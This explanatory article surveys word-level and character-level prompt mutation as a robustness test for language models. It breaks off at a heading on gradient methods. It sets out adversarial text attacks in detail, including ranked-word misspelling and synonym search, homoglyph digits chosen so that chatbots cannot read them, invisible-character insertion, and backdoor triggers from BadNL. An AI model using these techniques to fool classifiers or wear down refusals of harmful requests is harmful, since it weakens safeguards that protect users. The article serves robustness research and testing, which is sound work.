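# Word-level and string-level mutation of prompts as a stress test for language models

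## What prompt mutation tests, and where the idea came from

A prompt mutation is a small automatic edit to a prompt, the text given to a language model. The edit might swap two neighbouring letters, split a word with a stray space, insert an invisible character, or replace a word with a synonym. Testers send both versions to the model and compare the answers. If the edit doesn't change the task, the correct answer stays the same, so a model that solves the original but fails on the mutated copy probably depends on the surface form of the text.

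Researchers call each rule for editing a prompt an operator. String-level mutations change characters, spaces or symbols regardless of what the words mean, and most are character-level edits such as typos. Word-level mutations replace, delete, insert or reorder whole words. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that typos alone lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, by roughly 2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Even a drop this small can matter, because developers often rank models on narrower margins.

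### One answer key for many prompts

An arithmetic benchmark might ask how many passengers remain on a train carrying 48 after 15 get off. The correct answer is 33. A mutation operator that turns "passengers" into "passnegers" doesn't change that answer, so a tester can generate a hundred misspelled copies of the question and grade them all with the same answer key. But if an operator turns 48 into 84, the correct answer becomes 69, and a model that gives it will be marked wrong. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) exclude numbers from their simulated typing errors for this reason.

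A mutated prompt is semantically valid if its question and correct answer are unchanged. Romanou and colleagues use a working version of this standard, accepting an edit if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information that the model needs. By that standard, a mutated prompt may look ugly or lose some of its tone and still be valid.

Testers can also find mistakes without labelled answers. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral", but when they paraphrased the input, it answered "entailment", meaning that the sentence did follow. The two answers cannot both be right, so the model made at least one mistake. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes this test. Cho and colleagues found that checking against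 labels caught more faults overall, though comparing outputs also caught some that the labels missed.

An answer can also change by chance. When Hu and colleagues ran the same unmutated questions twice, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, even though they had set the models to pick the most likely next word every time. That share is the noise floor, and a mutation has to flip a larger share of answers before anyone can attribute the difference to the edit.

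### Tokens, embeddings and edit distance

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are often pieces of words. The model receives these tokens rather than letters. A common word such as "thanks" may be one token, but the tokenizer will probably split the misspelling "thakns" into several. An edit that a human reader barely notices can therefore give the model a quite different sequence.

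The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Word embeddings do the same for whole words, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. A program can therefore look for replacement words by comparing embeddings, but it may pick a word with the opposite meaning, since "hot" and "cold" also occur in similar contexts.

To say how small an edit is, testers usually count the steps between two strings. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ letters of one word and the first $j$ letters of the other, then

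$$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two current letters match and 1 if they differ. Consider "noise" and "nosie". The first two letters agree, so $d(2,2)=0$. Substituting "s" for "i" gives $d(3,3)=1$, and substituting "i" for "s" gives $d(4,4)=2$; inserting one letter and deleting another costs 2 as well. The final "e" matches, and the distance is 2.

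The Levenshtein distance seems too high for a swap of two adjacent letters, which a typist would regard as one slip. The Damerau–Levenshtein distance therefore adds the swap as a fourth kind of edit and counts it as one edit, so "noise" and "nosie" are 1 apart. Hu and colleagues base their typing errors on this version. Neither distance measures meaning, so "the bridge is not safe" and "the bridge is now safe" are only one substitution apart despite having opposite meanings.

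### Which part to edit, and what should happen

Most prompts in these experiments consist of an instruction that states the task ("Decide whether this review is positive or negative") and a sample that the task applies to, here the review. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the input as $[P, x]$, where $P$ is the instruction and $x$ is the sample, and mutate only $P$. They argue that because many samples share one instruction, a bad edit to it can spoil a whole batch of answers, whereas an edit to a sample spoils only one. Cho and colleagues make the same distinction but hold the instruction fixed and change only the sample, so that the outputs stay comparable. Two studies that both report on "typos in the prompt" may therefore have changed different parts of it.

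These tests may also differ in how the edit should affect the correct answer. In an invariance test, the answer should stay the same. In a directional test, it should change in a known way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced both names along with CheckList, a suite of behavioural tests for language systems. One of its invariance tests changes "no thanks" to "no thakns" in a message to an airline, which should not change the system's judgement of the message's sentiment. One of its directional tests adds "You are lame." to such a message, which should not make the judgement more positive. Cho and colleagues later collected 191 rules of this general type from earlier research. They label the rules for deleting characters, adding spaces or substituting synonyms "equivalence", and mostly label those for substituting antonyms or adding a negation "difference".

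### Origins in software testing

The word "mutation" comes from mutation testing, which *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, by Jia and Harman, traces back to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. In mutation testing, engineers alter a program, for example by changing `if (a > 0 && b > 0)` to `if (a > 0 || b > 0)`, so that "and" becomes "or", and then run the existing tests on it. If a test now gives a different result, it has "killed" the mutant, and the share of mutants killed measures how good the tests are. Prompt mutation keeps the vocabulary of mutants and operators but changes the input and leaves the model fixed. An invariance test on a language model needs mutated prompts that mean the same as the original, whereas in mutation testing an equivalent mutant, one that behaves exactly like the original program, is a nuisance because no test can kill it.

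The practice of testing systems with damaged input has a separate source, fuzzing. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe how one of them was working over a dial-up line on a stormy night when rain added stray characters to his commands. These characters crashed programs that should have handled them. The three then wrote a generator of random characters, named it fuzz, and used it to test 88 standard programs on seven versions of UNIX. Depending on the version, about a quarter to a third of the programs they tested crashed or hung.

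Miller and colleagues counted only crashes and endless loops, and did not check whether the output was correct. Those criteria would not work for language models, which hardly ever crash on strange text but return fluent answers that may be wrong.

Metamorphic testing deals with that gap. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, started from programs whose output nobody can easily check. Their examples include a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Verifying that a path really is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But if every connection runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so one can run the program in both directions and compare. Software engineers call the missing means of checking an output the oracle problem, and they call the rule that replaces it a metamorphic relation.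 Cho and colleagues write such a relation as an implication:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,x_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathcal{R}_o\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)$$

If the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are related by $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs of the program $f$ must be related by $\mathcal{R}_o$. For a typo test, $\mathcal{R}_i$ is "$x_2$ is $x_1$ with two letters swapped" and $\mathcal{R}_o$ is "the answers are the same".

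The approach is attractive mostly because it saves work. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that someone has to write a relation only once and can then use it to check any number of automatically generated inputs. But the implication is less dependable for language than for shortest paths, because a misspelling sometimes produces another real word and a synonym sometimes shifts the sense. Terragni's group checked 937 apparent violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults.

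### Origins in language processing

Machine translation researchers began studying misspellings separately. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) introduced spelling errors into French, German and Czech talks and had several systems translate them into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Under heavy noise, with one pair of letters swapped in every word of four letters or more, the score of one German system, Nematus, fell from 34.2 to 3.4. Real misspellings, collected from sources such as Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, lowered it to 10.7, though replacements were available for only about 40% of the words. A German speaker easily translated a similarly scrambled sentence that the systems could not. Current models tolerate misspellings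 far better, but this difference between human readers and machines is still the reason for running such tests.

The other source of the idea was work on adversarial examples. Around 2014, computer vision researchers showed that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a classifier mislabel it. Apart from invisible characters, any change to a text can be seen, so language researchers looked instead for edits that readers notice but that don't stop them from understanding the text as intended. Some used white-box methods, which need access to the model's internal parameters, and others used black-box methods, which need only its answers.

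CheckList drew on both histories in 2020. Ribeiro and colleagues credit software engineers' metamorphic tests for their invariance and directional tests, and they included misspellings among the edits. Swapping one character with its neighbour changed 3.8% to 10.4% of the predictions made by five sentiment classifiers, including commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

### Neighbouring techniques

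Small mutations are one of several ways to perturb an input. The others that recur in this literature are:

- Paraphrase: rewriting a whole sentence so that it means the same in different words.
- Reformatting: changing the layout, for instance the way a question lists its answer options, and leaving the wording alone.
- Padding: putting spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt.
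- Added context: supplying extra material such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal.
- Distracting sentences: appending irrelevant text, such as the phrase "and true is true" that Zhu and colleagues attach to instructions.
- Gradient-guided edits: using the model's internal derivatives to find the characters or words whose change would raise its error most.

### Ordinary errors and worst cases

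People mutate prompts either to estimate how well a model handles the mistakes users ordinarily make or to find out how badly it can fail when someone chooses the mistake carefully. The same mutation operator can serve both purposes, but the results differ.

For ordinary errors, testers draw mutations at random, without looking at the model's response, and average the results. For the worst case they run a search-based attack, which tries many edits and keeps those that push the model towards an error. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, $y$ the correct answer, $\delta$ the edit and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of edits that the tester allows. The two quantities are then

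$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}[f(x+\delta);y]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\,\mathcal{L}[f(x+\delta);y]$$

The expression on the left averages over edits drawn from some distribution $D$, while the one on the right takes the maximum over everything in $\mathcal{C}$. If both cover the same edits, the maximum is at least as high as the average and may be much higher. Suppose a model fails on 2% of randomly misspelled versions of a question. A tester who tries one version sees a failure 2% of the time. If failures are independent, a tester who tries 50 and keeps the worst sees a failure with probability $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Failures aren't fully independent, because some questions are more fragile than others, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 2%.

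*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) compares typos selected by a search with typos drawn from a dictionary of common mistakes and placed in randomly chosen words and letters. The searched typos lowered performance by an average of 8.5% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 5.8% on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and 6.3% on MMLU. The random typos lowered it by 2.6%, 0.3% and 0.6%, respectively. The drop from searched typos was therefore roughly three times as large on GSM8K and nearly twenty times as large on BBH, so no fixed factor converts one kind of result into the other. GPT-4's performance barely changed even with the searched typos.

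Such comparisons usually use the performance drop rate, the share of the original score that a model loses after mutation. A fall from 80% to 72% is a loss of 8 percentage points and a drop rate of 10%. In tests by Hu and colleagues, keyboard errors caused drop rates between 0.9% and 5.9%, averaged over six benchmarks and five openly available models, most with seven or eight billion parameters.

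Random mutations are not necessarily realistic. Hu and colleagues base five of their six keyboard operators on specific typing slips, such as hitting a neighbouring key. The sixth, which replaces a letter with any other letter, is a control that imitates no human error. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) also generate their mutations without reference to the model's responses, but they do so to check whether the model keeps refusing harmful requests when the wording varies. Their test concerns consistency more than typing errors.

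PromptRobust finds its edits by search, but its stated aim is to simulate errors that users might naturally make. Zhu and colleagues support this with a survey in which at least 85% of participants judged the edited instructions acceptable. That is decent evidence that a person could have typed them, but it doesn't show how often anyone would. The search also selects the edits that hurt performance most, however rare they are in real use.

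## How character, string and word mutations are made

Any mutation operator can be tried on a short arithmetic problem such as this one:

> A busy doctor sees 7 patients an hour. How many patients does the doctor see in 3 hours?

The prompt has 18 words and 67 letters, and its answer is 21. A human reader would still understand it after most small edits. A few edits change the question, though, and you can't always tell which ones from the operator's name.

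### Editing letters, spaces and symbols

String-level operators might turn the start of the prompt into the following (raised dots stand for spaces):

| Operator | Possible result | Effect on tokens | Still 21? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A busy docor sees 7 patients | "doctor" probably breaks into pieces | Yes |
| Insertion | A busy docktor sees 7 patients | Same | Yes |
| Random substitution | A busy docqor sees 7 patients | Same | Yes |
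| Keyboard-neighbour error | A busy dovtor sees 7 patients | Same | Yes |
| Adjacent swap | A busy doctro sees 7 patients | One token becomes two or three | Yes |
| Shuffled letters | A busy rcotod sees 7 patients | Several short fragments | Yes, if the reader can unscramble it |
| Merged words | A busydoctor sees 7 patients | "doctor" loses its leading space and may get a different token | Yes |
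| Split word | A busy doc tor sees 7 patients | Two or more tokens replace one | Yes |
| Extra space | A busy··doctor sees 7 patients | A space token may appear | Yes |
| Look-alike letter | A busy dоctor sees 7 patients (the first "o" is Cyrillic) | "doctor" probably breaks into pieces | Yes |
| Invisible character | A busy doc[U+200B]tor sees 7 patients | Pieces of the word with something between them | Yes |
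| Substitution in a numeral | A busy doctor sees 9 patients | One digit replaces another | No, 27 |

The effect of a mutation on tokens depends on the tokenizer. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizer. The tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.2 both encode "doctor" as a single token. When its last two letters are swapped, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". ByT5, which works on single bytes, produces six one-letter tokens for either spelling, and only the order of the last two changes.

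Some typos leave a word as a single token. A tokenizer trained on a lot of web text may have a token for "teh", because the misspelling is common there. A typo can also produce another real word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, one ordinary token replaced another, yet 6 of the 14 models then got the answer wrong. Token count is therefore a poor measure of how disruptive an edit is.

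Keyboard-neighbour operators need a map of the keys. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a typo generator, MULTYPO, on the real keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It swaps two adjacent letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them, since such slips often happen when the hands are poorly synchronised. It could produce "doctro", because the right hand types "o" and the left hand "r", but never "dotcor", because the left hand types both "c" and "t". Hu and colleagues also distinguish between striking a neighbouring key instead of the right one ("dovtor"), striking both ("docvtor") and holding a key down too long ("docttor"). The last two leave all the original letters in place.

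Editing the spaces in a prompt can change how a word is tokenized even when its letters stay the same. Many tokenizers have one token for "hello" and another for "hello" with a space in front, and *Say Anything but This* (2026) identifies such pairs as a primary source of tokenizer-related errors. An edit can also move a space one letter later. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("day count") becomes "güns ayısı", and Llama 3.2's tokenizer produces four tokens instead of two.

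Substituting look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, works because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate codes for some letters that most fonts draw identically. The substitution requires a table of such pairs. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of edits to source code, cites two tables published by the Unicode Consortium, one of characters that are meant to look the same and one of characters that people often confuse. The first is safer if the edit has to be invisible.

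Look-alike digits are more troublesome. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes choosing a substitute for "7" by showing candidates to popular chatbots and keeping one that they can't identify but that people read easily. A person given the altered prompt would still answer 21. The model, however, may be unable to tell how many patients the doctor sees, in which case its failure is weak evidence about its arithmetic. A human reader would call the edit valid, but it arguably removes information that the model needs, which Romanou and colleagues don't allow.

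Some characters are invisible. *BadNL* (2020), which uses them as secret triggers planted in text classifiers, lists the zero-width space (U+200B), non-joiner (U+200C) and joiner (U+200D). *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the 256 variation selectors, which normally select between alternative forms of the preceding character. It inserts one, two or three after every visible character and every space, which forces the tokenizer to split words into single letters with noise in between. With three after each, the 88-character doctor prompt would contain 264 invisible characters and look the same.

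Invisible characters are sometimes part of correct spelling. Farsi uses the zero-width non-joiner to control how letters connect, so adding or removing one there is closer to an ordinary spelling mistake. Some tokenizers also clean the text first. The tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, converts circled, full-width and other styled letters into plain ones, which undoes any mutation that relies on them before the model receives the prompt. For this reason, it helps to check that the original and mutated prompts produce different tokens.

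### Replacing, adding, deleting and moving words

Word-level operators produce tidier text, but they put the answer at greater risk:

| Operator | Possible result | Effect on tokens | Still 21? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonym | A busy medico sees 7 patients an hour. | A rare word, probably in pieces | Yes, if the medico is the doctor |
| Neighbour in ordinary embeddings | A busy doctor sees 7 patients a minute. | One common word replaces another | No, 1,260 |
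| Neighbour in counter-fitted embeddings | A busy physician sees 7 patients an hour. | One common word replaces another | Yes, if the physician is the doctor |
| Masked-language-model proposal | A young doctor sees 7 patients an hour. | One common word replaces another | Yes |
| Nearest-token replacement | A busy doctors sees 7 patients an hour. | One token replaces another | Yes |
| Deletion of function words | A busy doctor sees 7 patients hour. How many patients does the doctor see 3 hours? | Two short words vanish | Yes |
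| Deletion of an adjective | A doctor sees 7 patients an hour. | One word vanishes | Yes |
| Insertion | A busy rural doctor sees 7 patients an hour. | One word more | Yes |
| Reordering of sentences | How many patients does the doctor see in 3 hours? A busy doctor sees 7 patients an hour. | Nearly the same tokens in a new order | Yes |
| Exchange of two words | A busy doctor sees 3 patients an hour. How many patients does the doctor see in 7 hours? | Same tokens, two of them exchanged | Yes, by luck |

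WordNet is a lexical database that groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. The operator replaces a word with another from the same set, but it has to choose the set that matches the word's meaning in the prompt. "See" shares one set with "understand", so the wrong choice can change "sees 7 patients an hour" to "understands 7 patients an hour", which alters the problem. Repeated words are also a problem, because if the operator changes only the first "doctor" to "physician", a careful reader might wonder whether the physician and the doctor mentioned later are the same person.

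Moshood and colleagues guard against some of these errors. Their operator replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, rejects any replacement that is a different part of speech, and adjusts the replacement's ending to fit the sentence. For example, it may change "the best place" to "the nicest spot".

Even a perfect synonym can change how the text splits into tokens, which can help a model as well as hurt it. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "bury", which one tokenizer splits into "b" and "ury". In another of the paper's examples, replacing words split this way with synonyms corrected a model's answer about whether one sentence followed from another.

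A masked language model is trained to predict hidden words. To use one as a mutation operator, a tester hides a word of the prompt and replaces it with one of the model's most likely predictions. These usually fit the grammar because the model uses the whole sentence, but they can change the meaning. In "A busy doctor sees 7 patients an hour", "dentist" is as plausible a replacement for "doctor" as "physician", but it leaves the doctor's rate unknown. Replacing "busy" is safer only because the answer doesn't depend on it.

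Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, replace tokens rather than words. They pick each replacement at random from the ten tokens whose embeddings are most similar to that of the original token. The replacement may be a plural, a capitalised variant or a fragment of a word. Because it depends on the tokenizer and embeddings of the model under test, two models may receive different mutated prompts from the same original.

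Deletion and insertion are simple to program. Hu and colleagues drop every second article or preposition, so the doctor prompt loses "an" and "in". Moshood and colleagues delete adjectives and adverbs, or insert new ones from WordNet where the grammar allows, after filtering out rare words. Both operations suit their prompts, which are harmful requests that a model should refuse with or without the extra adjective. In arithmetic problems, the same operations can change the question, as when "red" is deleted from "How many red marbles are left?" or "rarely" is added before "sees 7 patients an hour".

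Reordering can move whole sentences or single words. Hu and colleagues put the question before the facts, which does not change the answer. Swapping the 7 and the 3 also keeps the answer at 21, but only because 7 × 3 equals 3 × 7. Swapping the numbers changes the question, so the mutated prompt is not semantically valid, but this can't be detected by checking the response against an answer key.

### How counter-fitting separates antonyms

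Opposites are often neighbours in ordinary embeddings. In GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "east" are "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, repair finished embeddings with the help of two lists, one of synonym pairs $S$ and one of antonym pairs $A$. They measure the distance between two words as $d = 1-\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their vectors, and then move the vectors so as to minimise

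$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\max(0,\,1-d'_{uw})\;+\sum_{(u,w)\in S} d'_{uw}\;+\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\max(0,\,d'_{ij}-d_{ij})$$

Here $d$ is the distance before the move, $d'$ is the distance after it, and $N(i)$ is the set of words that started out close to word $i$. The first sum penalises antonyms that are closer than 1, the distance at which their vectors are at right angles. If "east" and "west" start at a distance of 0.2, the penalty is 0.8, and it reaches zero once they are 1 apart. The second sum pulls synonyms together. The third penalises any increase in the distance between a word and its original neighbours, which preserves most of the information in the original embeddings and moves words that appear on neither list along with their neighbours.

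Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words. The procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", while "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the neighbours of "expensive". The correlation between GloVe's distances and human ratings of similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

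Counter-fitting is much better at removing opposites than at removing words that are merely related. It did not fix "breakfast" and "dinner", which were among the worst false synonyms in another set of embeddings. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC". "Hour" and "minute" are also related words rather than opposites, so counter-fitting alone may not prevent the swap that turns 21 into 1,260.

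Testers therefore filter the candidate replacements. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) take a word's eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, drop any beyond a distance limit, and reject a replacement if the resulting text is much less likely than the original under a language model. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced ATTRACT-REPEL, a successor to counter-fitting. It pulls a synonym pair together only if some other word is closer than the synonym, whereas counter-fitting does so regardless of where other words lie. Testers still use the older counter-fitted vectors, as Moshood and colleagues did in 2026.

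### Settings that decide severity

The most prominent setting is the share of words to change, which studies define differently. Zhao and colleagues multiply the typo rate by the number of words and insert that many typos, so at 70% the 18 words of the doctor prompt would get 13 typos. Zhuo and colleagues also test 70%, but they count only words of three or more letters, and the prompt has 13 of these. They make a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion in each word they select, so about 9 words would get 36 edits in total. "Doctor" might become "docor", then "dicor", then "dicro" and finally "dicmro", which few readers would recognise. Two results at "70% noise" can therefore differ almost threefold in the number of edits.

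The number of typos can itself be random. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) draws it from a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and then changes one letter in each of that many tokens. Raising the probability raises the expected number of typos, but two prompts at the same setting may get different numbers. Hu and colleagues instead fix the share of words changed (from 6% to 100%) and the edit distance within each word (from one to three edits). Varying these separately makes it possible to tell whether many lightly damaged words are worse than a few badly damaged ones.

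Mutation methods also differ in which parts of a prompt they change. Because long words attract more typos, MULTYPO picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length. It is therefore twice as likely to pick "patients" (eight letters) as "an" (two). Within a word, it puts more typos in the middle and at the end, where typists make more mistakes. After each typo it halves that word's weight, which spreads the typos over more words. These choices make the errors more realistic but leave some parts of a prompt almost untested. Sternfeld and colleagues instead mutate every token in turn. In their coding prompts, edits in the middle did the most harm on average.

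Finally, most operators skip certain protected items:

- Numerals and number words. MULTYPO skips any word that contains an entry on its list, so if "eight" is on the list, "weight" is safe too.
- Names, pronouns and negations, which Moshood and colleagues exclude from synonym swaps.
- Code. In programming tasks, Hu and colleagues edit only the plain-language description and leave the function's name, its arguments and the worked examples intact.
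- Answer options and formatting instructions, so that a wrong answer doesn't simply reflect a damaged answer sheet.

Zhao and colleagues concede that protecting numbers and names from mutation makes their typos slightly less realistic, since people do mistype both. They accept this because otherwise the scores would partly reflect altered quantities.

### Counting the possible mutations

Even a short prompt has far more mutated versions than anyone could test. If an operator replaces exactly $k$ of a prompt's $n$ letters, each with one of the 25 other letters of the alphabet, the number of versions is

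$$\binom{n}{k}\,25^{k}$$

A prompt of 100 letters, about 1.5 times as long as the doctor prompt, has 2,500 possible single substitutions, which is a manageable number. It has 4,950 × 625, or about 3.1 million, double substitutions, which would take 36 days to test at one model call per second. It has about 2.5 billion triple substitutions.

The number of possible versions grows even faster with word replacement, because every word can change at once. If each of 20 words has 10 substitutes, every position has 11 options, including the original word, for a total of $11^{20}$, or about $6.7\times10^{20}$. Capping the number of replaced words greatly reduces this total. *SAFER* (2020) defines its attacks with such a cap, $R$, and notes that the number of candidates grows exponentially with it. In the 20-word example, a cap of one gives 200 mutated versions, a cap of two gives 19,200, and a cap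 of three gives about 1.16 million.

Longer texts have too many possible versions to try them all, so a cap is needed. Jia and colleagues calculated how many versions of each film review in a standard dataset their word lists allowed. The median was $10^{31}$ and the maximum was $10^{271}$.

Testers can sample mutations at random, run a search or, if the edits are small enough, do a partial sweep. Sternfeld and colleagues made 18 mutations of each token (six single-letter changes, six three-letter changes and six token replacements), which is about 2,100 versions of a 117-token prompt. Their sweep covers every position but never combines edits at different positions. At most positions where mutations had any effect, only a few of the 18 changed whether the generated code was both working and secure, so a tester who tried one mutation per token would have missed many of the failures.

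## Searching for the worst mutation, and proving that none exists

Since testers can't try every combination of edits, they have to search for a damaging one. In the earlier notation, they want the edit $\delta$ in the permitted set $\mathcal{C}$ that makes the error $\mathcal{L}$ as large as possible. If a search finds the edit $\hat\delta$, then

$$\mathcal{L}[f(x+\hat\delta);y]\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\mathcal{L}[f(x+\delta);y]\;\le\;U$$

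Finding an edit that makes the model fail proves that it can fail, but not finding one proves very little, since a better search might have succeeded. Ruling out failure requires proving an upper bound $U$ that no permitted edit can exceed. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a software library that builds every attack from four parts. Applied to the doctor prompt, they might be:

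- a goal, such as any answer other than 21;
- a set of edits, such as swaps of adjacent letters;
- constraints, such as leaving numerals alone and changing at most two words;
- a search method, which decides which edits to try and which to keep.

The library rebuilds 16 published attacks in this way. Many of them share most of their parts, so a new attack may beat an old one because of looser constraints rather than a better search.

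Half of the 16 use the same search method. They rank the words by how much the model relies on them, then work down the ranking, keeping the most damaging edit to each word and never going back. For a text of 20 words with 10 substitutes each, this takes at most about 220 queries (20 to rank the words and 200 to try the substitutes), whereas trying every possible version would take $11^{20}$. This kind of search, called greedy, can miss edits that do damage only in combination.

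### Misspelling the important words

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which needs only a classifier's output scores. It can rank words in four ways. The simplest replaces a word with a placeholder meaning "unknown" and measures how far the score for the predicted label falls. Another compares the score for the text up to and including the word with the score for the text before it. A third compares the score for the text from the word onward with the score for the text after it, and the fourth combines the second and third. DeepWordBug then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts letters in the highest-ranked words until it reaches a fixed limit on edits.

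The main target was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. It had a fixed dictionary and treated every other word as the same unknown word, so misspelling "team" as "texm" amounted to erasing it. Current language models split such a word into pieces, which preserves some of the information.

On AG's News, a dataset of news items on four topics, DeepWordBug lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 24.8%, while misspelling randomly chosen words lowered it only to 89.3%. The size of this gap is hard to explain. The budget allowed 30 misspelled words and the average item has about 41, so any two choices of 30 words in an average item share at least 19. Misspelling three-quarters of the words in a text is also no longer a small mutation.

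Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, made the edits more selective. Their attack works in four steps:

1. Classify each sentence on its own, discard those that don't get the same label as the whole text, and start with the one that supports the label most strongly.
2. Delete each word of that sentence in turn and rank the words by how far the score falls.
3. Make five versions of the top word: one with a space inserted, one with a letter deleted, one with two letters swapped, one with a look-alike or neighbouring-key character, and one replaced by a word with a similar embedding.
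4. Keep the version that lowers the score most, and move on to the next word until the label changes or the text drifts too far from the original.

On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews averaging 215 words, TextBugger changed every label that Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment services had got right. It edited 1.2% of the words for Amazon and 5.7% for Microsoft. DeepWordBug edited 10% of the words and succeeded on 68.1% of the reviews for Amazon and 56.3% for Microsoft.

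### Replacing the important words

TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, uses synonyms instead of misspellings. It scores each word $w_i$ by deleting it:

$$I(w_i)=F_y(x)-F_y(x\setminus w_i)$$

Here $F_y$ is the classifier's score for the correct label $y$. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score. It skips function words such as "the", and for each remaining word it takes up to 50 neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings described earlier. It rejects neighbours that are a different part of speech or that make the sentence too different from the original, according to a separate sentence-embedding model. If any surviving candidates change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the score most and moves to the next word.

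In one negative film review, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier then labeled the review positive. Human judges gave the original and altered film-review sentences the same label 92% of the time.

The ranking matters a great deal. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a masked language model from Google that they had fine-tuned as a classifier. Its accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when they chose words by rank, but to 68.3% when they edited the same share of words at random. The sentence-similarity limit mattered much less, since removing it would have lowered accuracy under attack on IMDB from 13.6% to 11.2%.

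*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes its replacements from BERT. It ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, but leaves the original word visible when generating replacements, which pulls the suggestions towards that word's meaning. A single pass through BERT yields suggestions for every position. Because BERT doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, the attack also removes known antonyms from the suggestions in sentiment tasks.

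| Attack | Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | LSTM, news topics | 90.5% | 24.8% | At most proportional to length |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, IMDB reviews | 90.9% | 11.4% | 454 |
| TextFooler | BERT, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 60 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 89.4% | 7.4% | 16 |

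Ranking the words of an average IMDB review takes about 215 queries, one per word, which leaves roughly 900 of TextFooler's queries for trying synonyms and about 240 of BERT-Attack's. An earlier attack used a genetic algorithm, which creates new versions from the most damaging ones so far. It needed 6,493 queries and still left accuracy at 45.7%, though it was tested on only 50 reviews.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the BERT classifier had 110 million parameters, a small fraction of the number in a current language model, and chose from a short list of labels. The attack methods have stayed in use longer than the models they targeted, and in PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues later used all four on instructions.

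### Using gradients

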